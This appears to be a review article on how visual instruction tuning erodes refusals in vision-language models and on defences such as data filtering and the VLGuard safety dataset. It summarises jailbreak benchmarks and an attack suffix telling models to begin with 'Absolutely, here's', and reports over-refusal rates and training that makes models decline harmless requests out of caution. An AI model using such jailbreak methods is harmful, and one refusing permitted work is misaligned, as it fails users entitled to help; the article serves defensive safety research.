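# Safety-aware visual instruction tuning: limiting safety loss when language models are trained on images

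## How vision-language models are trained and how their safety is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, which in most cases has already learned to refuse harmful requests. They then train the combined model on images paired with questions and model answers. This training, called visual instruction tuning, teaches the model to talk about images, but it also tends to weaken the refusals. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that popular vision-language models answered more harmful text requests than the language models they were built on. Safety loss is this decline in a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

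Safety-aware visual instruction tuning refers to methods used during or just after training on images to limit a language model's loss of safety. Some change the data by filtering out harmful examples or adding examples of refusal. Others limit how much training can change the language model, or repair the model afterwards. Judging these methods requires some knowledge of what the training changes and how researchers count harmful answers.

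### Architecture and training stages

A vision-language model commonly has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. The projector, a small network, converts these into vectors that the language backbone can read. The backbone, which is the pretrained language model, reads a sequence of vectors and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

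Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the pattern with LLaVA, an open model whose successor became a standard subject of safety experiments. They joined the CLIP image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. For an image $X_v$, an encoder $g$ and a projection matrix $W$, the backbone receives

$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v).$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same width as the backbone's word embeddings, so the model can process the image as a sequence of extra tokens alongside the question. Later that year, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution, and called the result LLaVA-1.5. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), points out that a model built this way inherits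 the backbone's weaknesses to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusals) and that the image gives attackers another way to exploit them.

Training runs in two stages. In the first, the LLaVA team trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, and kept the encoder and backbone weights fixed, or "frozen". In the second, they trained the projector and backbone together on 158,000 instruction examples, with the encoder still frozen. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. LLaVA-1.5 keeps the two stages but uses 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second, which also includes academic question sets and some text-only conversations.

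The projector is trained first because an untrained one would feed the backbone vectors unlike any it was trained on. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) states that the first stage is meant to prevent such inputs in the second. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that a projector-only stage is low-risk because it leaves the backbone's existing abilities undisturbed. Stage one doesn't change the backbone's weights, so its answers to text-only requests, including refusals, stay the same. Any safety loss on plain text must therefore come from stage two. However, even an unchanged backbone may never have learned to refuse a request that reaches it through an image.

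According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers now usually update every part of the model during instruction tuning, including the image encoder, and often follow it with reinforcement learning. The report also describes an alternative, native multimodal pretraining, in which images are introduced while the language model is still learning language. This approach needs far more image data and can make early training unstable. It also changes the safety question, because there is not yet a finished, safety-trained language model whose refusals the images could erode.

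### The training loss and the weights it changes

Visual instruction tuning is supervised: the model sees an image and an instruction, and training raises the probability of the answer in the dataset. Let the answer $X_a$ consist of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$. With $\theta$ for the trainable weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v,\, X_{\text{instruct},<i},\, X_{a,<i}\right),$$

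where the conditions are the image and all instruction and answer tokens that come before $x_i$. An answer token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The image and the question shape the prediction, but the model earns nothing for predicting them. The convention has lasted: *GroundAnything* (2026) still computes the loss on multimodal examples from the assistant's responses only. What the model learns about when to comply thus comes entirely from how the answers in the data begin and continue.

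In full fine-tuning, every weight of the backbone may change. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper technique. It keeps an original weight matrix $M$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$M' = M + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $r$, the rank, sets how thin $A$ and $B$ are and $\alpha$ scales the addition. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, used $r = 128$ and $\alpha = 256$ for their LoRA runs. At that rank a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 1 million trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *SQ-LLaVA* (2024) justifies the choice on the ground that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when a large model learns from a fairly small dataset, and *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) applies it to LLaVA-1.5 by training the projector and LoRA matrices on a frozen backbone.

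LoRA saves memory and computing time, but it does not by itself preserve the model's refusals. Although the stored matrix $M$ stays frozen, the running model uses $M'$, so its behaviour can still change a lot.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues observe that nearly every reply in conversation-style instruction data does what the user asked, and they call the result a compliance bias. Training raises the probability of openings that lead into an answer. Because the probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one, this lowers the probability of starting with "I'm sorry", and no example in the data counteracts the effect.

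A hypothetical example shows how this can affect harmful requests that never appear in the data. Suppose a model begins each reply with either a refusal or an answer, and refuses request $x$ with probability $\sigma(h(x) + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $h(x)$ is how strongly the model's internal features mark the request as harmful, and $b$ is a general tendency to refuse that applies equally to all requests. If a harmful request has $h = 3$ and $b$ starts at 0, the model refuses it 95% of the time. A harmless request with $h = -3$ already gets an answer 95% of the time, but training on it still pushes $b$ down because a lower $b$ slightly reduces the loss (the slope is $\sigma(h+b)$, about 0.05 at the start). Over hundreds of thousands of such examples, these small changes in $b$ add up. By $b = -2$ the model refuses the harmful request only 73% of the time, and by $b = -4$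 only 27%. Since $h$ has not changed, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it answers more of both.

Real networks have no single parameter $b$, but the sketch helps describe a disagreement in the literature. Zong and colleagues describe safety loss as forgetting, which would correspond to a shrinking gap in $h$. Wang and colleagues argue that the safety training is "not lost but rather obscured", which is closer to a fall in $b$. Their reading also explains why images matter so much. The backbone learned to refuse from text, whereas almost every image in visual training comes with a compliant answer, so the presence of an image can become a cue to comply. The two accounts call for different remedies. If only $b$ has fallen, examples of refusal on almost any subject might restore it, but if the gap in $h$ has shrunk, the model needs to be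 trained on harmful requests again. Actual training sets also contain some harmful answers, which makes the causes harder to separate.

### The safety objective

Most of the defences add a second goal to the ordinary one. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write it in a general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The unsafe data $D_u$ contains harmful requests, with or without images, and the retained data $D_r$ contains ordinary examples that preserve the model's skills. The weight $\gamma \geq 0$ sets how much the ordinary examples count. Researchers commonly use the answer-token loss above for $\ell_r$. They have more options for $\ell_u$, which may be the same loss with a refusal as the target answer, a preference loss that compares a better answer with a worse one, or an unlearning loss that suppresses the harmful output without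 supplying a refusal to imitate.

Many experiments never set $\gamma$ by hand. They pour refusal examples and ordinary examples into one dataset and average the loss, and the proportions do the work. With $n_u$ refusal examples and $n_r$ ordinary ones, the pooled average is

$$\frac{n_u \ell_u + n_r \ell_r}{n_u + n_r},$$

which has the same minimum as the general objective with $\gamma = n_r / n_u$. Two thousand refusals among LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples give a $\gamma$ of about 330. The same two thousand beside 5,000 ordinary examples give 2.5. Adding safety data to the main training run (mixed fine-tuning) and running a short safety round on a finished model (post-hoc fine-tuning) can therefore exert very different pressure with identical refusals, quite apart from the difference in timing.

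Among other defences, filtering removes items from the training data, and freezing limits which parts of $\theta$ training can change. Weight merging combines models after training, without changing the objective.

### Attack success rate, over-refusal and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and each study sets its own rule for what counts as answering. A lower ASR means a safer model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, here mostly questions about images.

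ASR means little without the other two measures. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, an undefended model might answer 60 of the harmful ones and refuse 2 of the harmless ones, for an ASR of 60% and an over-refusal rate of 2%. A program that refuses every request would have an ASR of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Comparing models between these extremes requires judgement. If one defended model answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 12 harmless ones, while another answers 1 and refuses 40, the second has the lower ASR, but most users would prefer the first.

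Utility scores drop when a model refuses everything, but may not drop when it refuses only some harmless questions. Ordinary visual questions ask about things like the colour of a shirt or the text on a label. They seldom contain words that sound dangerous, so a model can start refusing questions with such words without losing accuracy on these tasks. Zong and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the already trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on safety data alone. Its average score on two visual tasks went from 61.42% to 61.57%, while the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions it refused rose from 8.8% to 58.4%.

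### The recurring tests

AdvBench is the simplest test of harmfulness, with about 500 harmful text instructions on subjects such as discrimination and cybercrime. XSTest measures both how often a model answers unsafe questions and how often it refuses safe ones (over-refusal). It has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Papers often report the percentage of safe questions that the model answered, so over-refusal is 100% minus that figure.

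Two tests use images to convey harmful requests. FigStep presents 500 harmful questions on ten topics as text in images. MM-SafetyBench pairs requests with related pictures and puts the sensitive words in the image instead of the typed prompt. Both include some topics, such as financial or health advice, on which a cautious answer may be harmless, which complicates scoring.

Utility benchmarks include VQAv2, which has open questions about everyday photographs that call for a word or short phrase, and VizWiz, which has questions that visually impaired people asked about pictures. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from school subjects, some with images. MMBench tests a range of visual skills with multiple-choice questions and shuffles the options to detect guessing. Liu and colleagues reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.5% on VQAv2, 50.0% on VizWiz, 66.8% on the image questions of ScienceQA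 and 64.3% on MMBench. These baselines vary between papers. Zong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both reported about 55% for the original model on VizWiz, probably because they used the validation questions. That five-point difference is larger than many of the utility effects that safety papers discuss.

### Refusal phrases and judge models

The simplest scoring rule checks each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot assist". If none appears, the attack counts as a success. The rule is easy to run and repeatable, but it measures wording rather than harm. A rambling reply that misses the point counts as harmful, and so does a refusal phrased in words that are not on the list, while a reply that apologises and then complies counts as safe. Safety training on refusal data also teaches the model the phrases the rule checks for, so the scores favour that kind of training over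 a method that makes the model evasive.

The alternative to phrase matching is to have a second model, called a judge, read the reply and classify it. Judges also make mistakes. Llama-Guard, a classifier for harmful text, marked as safe a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote on request, which is partly why Zong and colleagues kept phrase matching as their main method. Wang and colleagues found that a later version detected illegal activity and hate speech but let through answers on government decisions, financial advice and health. They also kept phrase matching, though they conceded that it may exaggerate ASR.

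Chen and colleagues combine the two. They first set aside refusals, then ask a judge whether each remaining reply is relevant to the request. On a set of unsafe images from VLGuard, a safety dataset, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 5.66% of requests, gave irrelevant replies to 30.09%, and gave relevant replies, which they count as unsafe, to 64.25%. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share from 64% to 94%. However, the judge's instructions cover detail, clarity and relevance but not harm, so it may count a careful, harmless reply as unsafe and a sloppy, harmful one as irrelevant.

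The results for one and the same undefended model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, show how much rides on these choices.

| Test (ASR) | Zong and colleagues, phrases | Zong and colleagues, Llama-Guard | Wang and colleagues, phrases | Chen and colleagues, refusal check and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 26.5% | 11.0% | 24.5% | – |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 88.8% | 100% | 62% |
| MM-SafetyBench | – | – | 96.4% | 48.8% |

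Changing the scorer alone can more than halve a figure. In the first row, Zong and colleagues got 26.5% with phrases and 11.0% with Llama-Guard. The scorer cannot fully explain the differences on FigStep, where two teams that both used phrases got 90.4% and 100%. Their phrase lists may differ, but the same two teams' results on XSTest agree to within two points, so the cause is more likely how they ran the image test, such as the text they typed beside the picture or the settings for generating replies. Sample size also matters. Every FigStep figure from Chen and colleagues is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a subset of 50 questions, and with so few questions an ASR of 62% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. A drop in FigStep ASR from 100% to 5% in one paper is therefore not evidence of a better defence than a drop from 62% to 4% in another. Comparisons are sound when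 the same team ran the models on the same questions and scored them by the same rule.

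## Filtering harmful examples out of the training data

A vision-language model takes most of its weights from its language backbone, so researchers can measure safety loss by giving both the same harmful requests. Two teams did this in 2024 and found that the vision-language models answered more of them than their backbones did. One possible cause was the visual training data, which contained some harmful examples. Deleting these examples requires no new data and no change to the training method. Three teams have tried this, and the results were modest at best.

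### Vision-language models compared with their backbones

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, tested three pairs of models, each with a vision-language model and a text-only one: LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 and InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked 40 questions on eight prohibited subjects, such as fraud and invasion of privacy, first plainly and then with each of four jailbreak prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. The vision-language models received each prompt twice, once with a related picture and once with a blank white image. The researchers sorted all 1,800 replies by hand into refusals, neutral answers, harmful answers and other replies. Their agreement on a sample of 100 replies was fair but not high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

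All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna with a jailbreak prompt and 6% more without one. These are probably percentage points, since the team's chart plots shares of replies. The other two pairs showed the same pattern, with less harmful output overall. The models gave more harmful answers to plain questions when the picture was related, but more to jailbreak prompts when it was blank. The team suggested that a relevant picture also influences the reply and so weakens the effect of the jailbreak prompt, but did not test this.

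This comparison changes both the weights and the input, because the vision-language models always received an image. Zong and colleagues instead gave each language model and the vision-language model built on it the same text and no image. On AdvBench, Vicuna-7B had an ASR of 3.28% and LLaVA-1.5-7B had 6.45%. On XSTest's unsafe questions, the ASR rose from 9.5% to 26.5%. Harmful answers also increased with a different backbone and different training data. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B answered none of the AdvBench requests, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered 19.04%. Because the input contained no image, the extra harmful answers must come from changes to the backbone's weights.

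LLaVA also became more willing to answer harmless questions. Vicuna-7B refused 26% of XSTest's safe questions and LLaVA-1.5-7B only 8.8%. The log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to answers) fell by nearly the same amount on both sets, 1.23 on the unsafe questions and 1.29 on the safe ones. For the 13B models, they fell by 0.65 and 0.64. In the simple model of refusal given earlier, this happens when $b$, the general tendency to refuse, drops and $h$ stays the same. So although Zong and colleagues describe the safety loss as forgetting, their XSTest results fit Wang and colleagues' compliance bias at least as well. MiniGPT-v2 fits less well, with falls of 1.85 and 1.30, but the first figure is very uncertain because its backbone answered only six of the 200 unsafe questions.

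Current open models differ widely in safety. The benchmark paper *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-VL a safety score of 92.63%, so a model that reads images can still be fairly safe. It gives 91.75% to DeepSeek-LLM-Chat, a text model, and 61.59% to DeepSeek-VL-Base, a vision-language model from the same developer. The gap between the two DeepSeek models may not be due to training on images, because the text model was tested on one type of task and the vision-language model on five. The word "Base" also suggests that the vision-language model had not been through a chat model's safety training.

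*MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests by four open models fell by an average of 31.61% when the text came with an image. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the image requests, while the other two refused about half. Two judge models found that the versions of an unsafe request had the same intent in at least 97% of cases, so the image versions were probably not just vaguer. However, the comparison is between two inputs to a finished model, so some of the gap may reflect refusals that the backbone never learned rather than ones it lost.

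### Retraining LLaVA without the flagged samples

Much of the instruction data for vision-language models comes from other language models. LLaVA-1.5's training set includes ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Zong and colleagues ran the classifier Llama-Guard over the data, and it flagged 247 samples as unsafe, about one in 2,700. These included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at particular religions, talk of drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. The team expected the true number to be higher because Llama-Guard misses some harmful text.

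They then deleted the flagged samples and retrained LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the results below, the suffix is an added instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

| Model | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench ASR with suffix | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
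| LLaVA-7B, full | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-7B, full, cleaned | 5.77% | 73.27% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62% | 82.31% | 31.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA, cleaned | 5.96% | 75.96% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.38% | 49.81% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, full | 2.12% | 74.23% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, full, cleaned | 1.73% | 63.46% | 6.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA | 4.42% | 82.69% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
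| LLaVA-13B, LoRA, cleaned | 0.96% | 63.27% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

Some of these differences are small. The fall from 26.5% to 22.5% on XSTest is eight questions out of 200, and a second training run on the same data might have changed the figure by as much. But cleaning lowered the ASR in all twelve comparisons in the table, which would be unlikely if cleaning had no effect.

Cleaning undid more of the safety loss on some tests than on others. For the fully fine-tuned 7B model, it removed 4 of the 17 points that training had added on XSTest, and 5 of the 8.9 points on AdvBench with the suffix. Zong and colleagues conclude that the cleaned models remain substantially less safe than their backbones. That holds for the 7B models on XSTest and for both sizes under the suffix attack, but the cleaned 13B model answered 6.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions against Vicuna's 5.5%, a difference of two questions.

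### Why LoRA did worse on the uncleaned data

Although LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, it preserved less of the backbone's safety when used to train on the original data. The 7B model trained with LoRA answered 31.0% of XSTest's unsafe questions and 10.62% of AdvBench requests, compared with 26.5% and 6.45% for the fully fine-tuned model.

Zong and colleagues attribute the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning to LoRA learning more readily from small amounts of data. Only a few hundred of the 665,000 training examples are harmful, and LoRA may pick up their pattern while full fine-tuning mostly averages it out. If so, removing the harmful examples should close the gap. It did for the 7B model, where the results after cleaning were 21.5% for LoRA and 22.5% for full fine-tuning on XSTest, and 5.96% and 5.77% on AdvBench. The gap also closed for the 13B model on AdvBench,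 but LoRA remained four points worse on XSTest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, may also contribute to LoRA's extra risk. Researchers often set it higher for LoRA. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in their safety training. A higher rate would increase the effect of each harmful example, which is compatible with Zong and colleagues' account. But the extra risk would then come from the settings rather than from LoRA itself.

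### Filtering both text and images

Zong and colleagues used Llama-Guard to screen only the text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, also screened the images, in both training stages. They checked every question and answer with a newer classifier, LLaMA-Guard-3 8B, and every image with a detector for sexual images, and dropped an example if either its text or its image failed. They then trained LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the remaining data with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. LLaMA-2-Chat had been through much heavier safety training than Vicuna, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

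The safety loss was still severe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, a set of harmful text requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised with jailbreak tactics. The overall text ASR rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. WildJailbreak makes up nearly nine-tenths of that average, so it mainly reflects the model's resistance to jailbreaks. Plain requests succeeded less often than the average suggests, but still four times as often as before. The text ASR, measured every 400 training steps, climbed as training went on.

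The average ASR on three image benchmarks, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, was 96.2%, so a heavily safety-trained backbone and filtered data together gave almost no protection against harmful requests with images. This figure doesn't strictly measure a loss of safety, because the backbone can't take images and there is no earlier score for comparison.

The model averaged 51.4% across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages both before and after visual training, so the loss of refusals was not part of a general decline. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 68% to 19.6%, but the 68% figure is doubtful because Zong and colleagues found that the same LLaMA-2 backbone refused only 31.6% of those questions. The two teams may have used different prompts or scoring.

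The experiment's main gap is that it lacks a matching model trained on the unfiltered data, so the results show that filtering was not enough but don't show how much it helped. A repeat with Vicuna 7B doesn't fill this gap. Its text ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, but all four scores for the resulting model are identical to those Lee and colleagues report for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B. They may have used the public model, whose training data was never filtered.

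### A direct comparison on image requests

Chen and colleagues made the missing comparison as a baseline for their own method. They used LLaMA-Guard-3-11B-Vision, a classifier that reads the picture, instruction and answer together, to flag harmful examples. They removed every flagged example from both stages of LLaVA's training and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. They tested the results on VLGuard and on SPA-VL, another collection of safety questions about images.

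| LLaVA-1.5 version | VLGuard ASR, unfiltered | VLGuard ASR, filtered | SPA-VL ASR, unfiltered | SPA-VL ASR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full | 64.25% | 65.66% | 46.42% | 45.66% |
| 7B, LoRA | 64.72% | 67.19% | 44.91% | 45.28% |
| 13B, full | 68.10% | 67.65% | 50.19% | 52.08% |
| 13B, LoRA | 67.87% | 66.97% | 45.66% | 48.30% |

Filtering raised the ASR in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three, by less than three points each time. The rise from 64.25% to 65.66% is about six requests out of 442. There is no sign that filtering made the models more dangerous, but it didn't make them safer. It also did little harm to utility. For the fully fine-tuned 7B model, accuracy rose from 78.53% to 79.14% on VQAv2 and fell from 69.51% to 68.12% on ScienceQA. Refusals of harmless VLGuard questions stayed at 0.36%. With LoRA, however, the 7B model's refusals of harmless SPA-VL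 questions rose from 15.47% to 22.64%, with no gain in safety.

These results also suggest that LoRA's extra risk does not come only from absorbing the harmful samples. On MM-SafetyBench, 7B models trained on the unfiltered data had an ASR of 48.81% with full fine-tuning and 57.74% with LoRA. After filtering, the figures were 50.60% and 58.93%. The gap shrank only from 8.93 to 8.33 points, and it should have shrunk much more if the harmful samples were the only cause.

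Cleaning helped in Zong and colleagues' tests but not in these, most likely because the tests used different kinds of requests. Vicuna could already refuse harmful text requests, and removing bad examples eliminated one of the things weakening that ability. It had no comparable ability to refuse harmful requests about images, and filtering adds no examples that could teach it to do so.

### Harmful samples or the training itself

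Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptation process itself causes the safety loss, and work on other kinds of model supports this. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the ASR of two text models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, rose after further training on harmless mathematics, sentiment-labelling or code data, and rose more when the data included harmful samples. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected for their similarity to harmful ones raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

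The safety loss also depends on when the backbone learned safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a round of harmless mathematics training nearly quadrupled the ASR of text models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning, but barely changed the ASR of models that had learned it from the start of pretraining. Most popular backbones for vision-language models are in the first group, which may partly explain why visual training reduces their safety so much.

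One objection is that the filters are imperfect, so the "clean" data still contained harmful examples. Even if Llama-Guard had caught only one harmful sample in ten, LLaVA-1.5's instruction data would have held about 2,500, less than 0.4% of the total. But in Zong and colleagues' LoRA experiments, deleting just 247 samples cut the 7B model's XSTest ASR by 9.5 points, so a remainder of a few hundred could still do some harm.

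Lee and colleagues' experiment largely answers the objection, because they used LLaMA-Guard-3 8B both to filter the training text and to score the model's replies. The filtered data contained no question or answer that the classifier flagged as unsafe, yet it flagged the trained model's replies to more than half of the text requests. The filter may have missed kinds of harmful material that the classifier can't detect, but replies of those kinds wouldn't have raised the measured ASR. Missed samples could still have made the model more compliant in general, so they may have caused part of the safety loss, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it.

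A better content classifier would therefore probably recover little more. Another option is to remove examples that weaken refusals, even if nothing in them is harmful. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) finds such examples by comparing a text model's internal representations of each one with those of a reference set. Removing them lowered the ASR after fine-tuning more than earlier filters did. However, according to the paper, filtering alone cannot fully prevent the safety loss, and its experiments did not include vision-language models. Extending the method to visual data might be difficult, because if compliance bias is the main cause, nearly every example in the dataset contributes a little to the problem, and a filter can't remove them all.

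## VLGuard: adding 2,000 safety images to visual instruction tuning

If ordinary visual data pushes a model towards answering everything, developers can add examples that it should refuse. Zong and colleagues built such a dataset, VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. Adding its 2,000 training images cut the ASR on FigStep from about 90% to zero and barely changed accuracy on two visual tasks. The paper's title describes this as "almost no cost", but later teams who applied the same data to newer models found much larger side effects.

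### Building the dataset

The training images come from five existing collections. Privacy Alert, a set of Flickr photographs labeled as private or public, supplied 900, and Hateful Memes supplied 500. The rest are pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes (300), deceptive advertisements (200) and political memes (100).

The team gave each image to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with one long prompt. When GPT-4V classed an image as harmful, it wrote an instruction about the image and a refusal explaining what was wrong with the image. When it classed an image as safe, it wrote a harmless instruction with an ordinary answer, and an instruction that OpenAI's usage policy forbids with a refusal.

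The harmful material falls into four categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Risky behaviour is the broadest, covering violence, sexual content, politics and professional advice. In one example, the picture advertises a cure for ringing in the ears and the instruction is to follow its advice. The model is trained to decline because medical guidance should come from a qualified person. A careful answer to that request need not be harmful, so some of the data teaches the model to decline out of caution.

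The paper's main text counts 977 harmful and 1,023 safe training images. Its appendix has the two numbers the other way round, and the appendix's subcategory counts do add up to 1,023 harmful images. The discrepancy makes little difference to the training, because every image comes with exactly one refusal and each safe image adds one ordinary answer:

$$977 + 2 \times 1{,}023 = 3{,}023 \quad\text{or}\quad 1{,}023 + 2 \times 977 = 2{,}977.$$

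On either count VLGuard has 2,000 refusals and about 1,000 ordinary answers.

The labels are fairly noisy. One of the researchers reviewed 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's labels and agreed with GPT-4 on 81. The researcher disagreed with 11 of the 50 "safe" labels and 8 of the 50 "harmful" labels.

The test set has another 1,000 images from the same collections, 558 safe and 442 harmful, which make three subsets:

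- **Safe-Safe** pairs the safe images with harmless instructions. GPT-4V compares the model's reply with an answer that GPT-4V wrote earlier, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins.
- **Safe-Unsafe** pairs the same images with harmful instructions, so the model has to notice the harm in the words.
- **Unsafe** contains the harmful images, with one instruction each. Here the harm is in the picture, and the instruction may only ask what the image is about.

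The last two subsets, Safe-Unsafe and Unsafe, are scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests a model answers without a refusal phrase. Ten open models without VLGuard training answered 62% to 99% of the Safe-Unsafe requests and 42% to 99% of the Unsafe ones. The training and test images come from the same sources, and GPT-4V wrote both sets of instructions from the same prompt, so a low ASR on these subsets mostly shows that a model has learned to refuse requests like those in VLGuard's training set. FigStep, AdvBench and XSTest are better evidence of safety on other requests.

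### Mixed and post-hoc fine-tuning

In mixed fine-tuning, the team added VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's second-stage data and ran the second stage again with its usual settings. *Less is More* (2024), a paper on making vision-language models cheaper to run, lists the parts of that data, which total 665,000 examples. The safety share depends on whether one counts images or instruction-answer pairs:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{665{,}000} \approx 0.30\%, \qquad \frac{3{,}000}{668{,}000} \approx 0.45\%.$$

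Zong and colleagues quote the first figure. LLaVA-1.5 trains on the data once, in batches of 128 examples, so a batch contains about 0.4 refusals on average, and roughly two-thirds of batches contain none.

Surprisingly few refusals are enough to have an effect. This may be partly because most of the other examples do not compete with them directly, though the team did not test this. In the list in *Less is More*, only LLaVA's own 158,000 instruction examples and 40,000 ShareGPT conversations have no rule for the form of the answer. The others require a single word, an option letter, a short caption or a set of coordinates. Refusals make up about 1% of the open-ended examples, which are the ones most like harmful requests.

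For post-hoc fine-tuning, the team combined VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples chosen at random from the model's original training data, and trained LLaVA on the mixture for three epochs. A quarter of the examples were now refusals, or about 32 per batch. This run took fewer than 200 steps, compared with about 5,200 for the mixed run. Full fine-tuning of the 7B model took under an hour on two A100 GPUs, which many research groups can rent.

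### Results for LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2

Both methods worked on all three models. The LLaVA rows below report full fine-tuning, while MiniGPT-v2 uses LoRA throughout. As before, the suffix is the added instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's".

| Model | FigStep ASR | Safe-Unsafe ASR | Unsafe ASR | AdvBench ASR with suffix | XSTest ASR, unsafe questions | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
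| LLaVA-7B, original | 90.4% | 87.46% | 72.62% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-7B, post-hoc | 0% | 0.90% | 0.23% | 13.08% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA-7B, mixed | 0% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 10.58% | 4.0% | 17.6% |
| LLaVA-13B, original | 92.9% | 80.65% | 55.88% | 74.23% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, post-hoc | 0% | 1.25% | 0% | 6.15% | 2.0% | 22.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, mixed | 0% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 8.46% | 0.5% | 16.0% |
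| MiniGPT-v2, original | 93.6% | 88.17% | 87.33% | 22.50% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 2.0% | 5.19% | 12.37% | 4.81% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 0% | 6.27% | 10.18% | 5.10% | 4.0% | 16.0% |

The FigStep results are the most impressive. After training with VLGuard, all the LLaVA models refused every FigStep request, even though VLGuard was not built around pictures of typed-out requests. The 7B model trained on text-only refusals instead still answered 87% of the FigStep requests. The LoRA versions of LLaVA had similar results to the fully fine-tuned ones, so LoRA's extra risk on the uncleaned data had largely disappeared.

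The 7B models still answered 10% to 13% of the time under the suffix attack, which is a real weakness but well below the 69% for their backbone, Vicuna-7B. MiniGPT-v2 still answered about one in ten questions about harmful images. Its safety training was lighter. VLGuard made up only about 0.1% of the data in the mixed run, and the post-hoc run used one pass and a learning rate one-twentieth of that in LLaVA's LoRA runs.

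On XSTest, the share of safe questions that the 7B model answered fell from 91.2% to 80.8% after post-hoc training and to 82.4% after mixed training. Some of this drop came from a renewed rise in the model's general tendency to refuse ($b$ in the earlier sketch). But under mixed training the log-odds of refusal rose by 2.16 on the unsafe questions and by only 0.79 on the safe ones, so the model also became better at distinguishing them. It did better than its backbone, Vicuna-7B, on both the safe and the unsafe questions.

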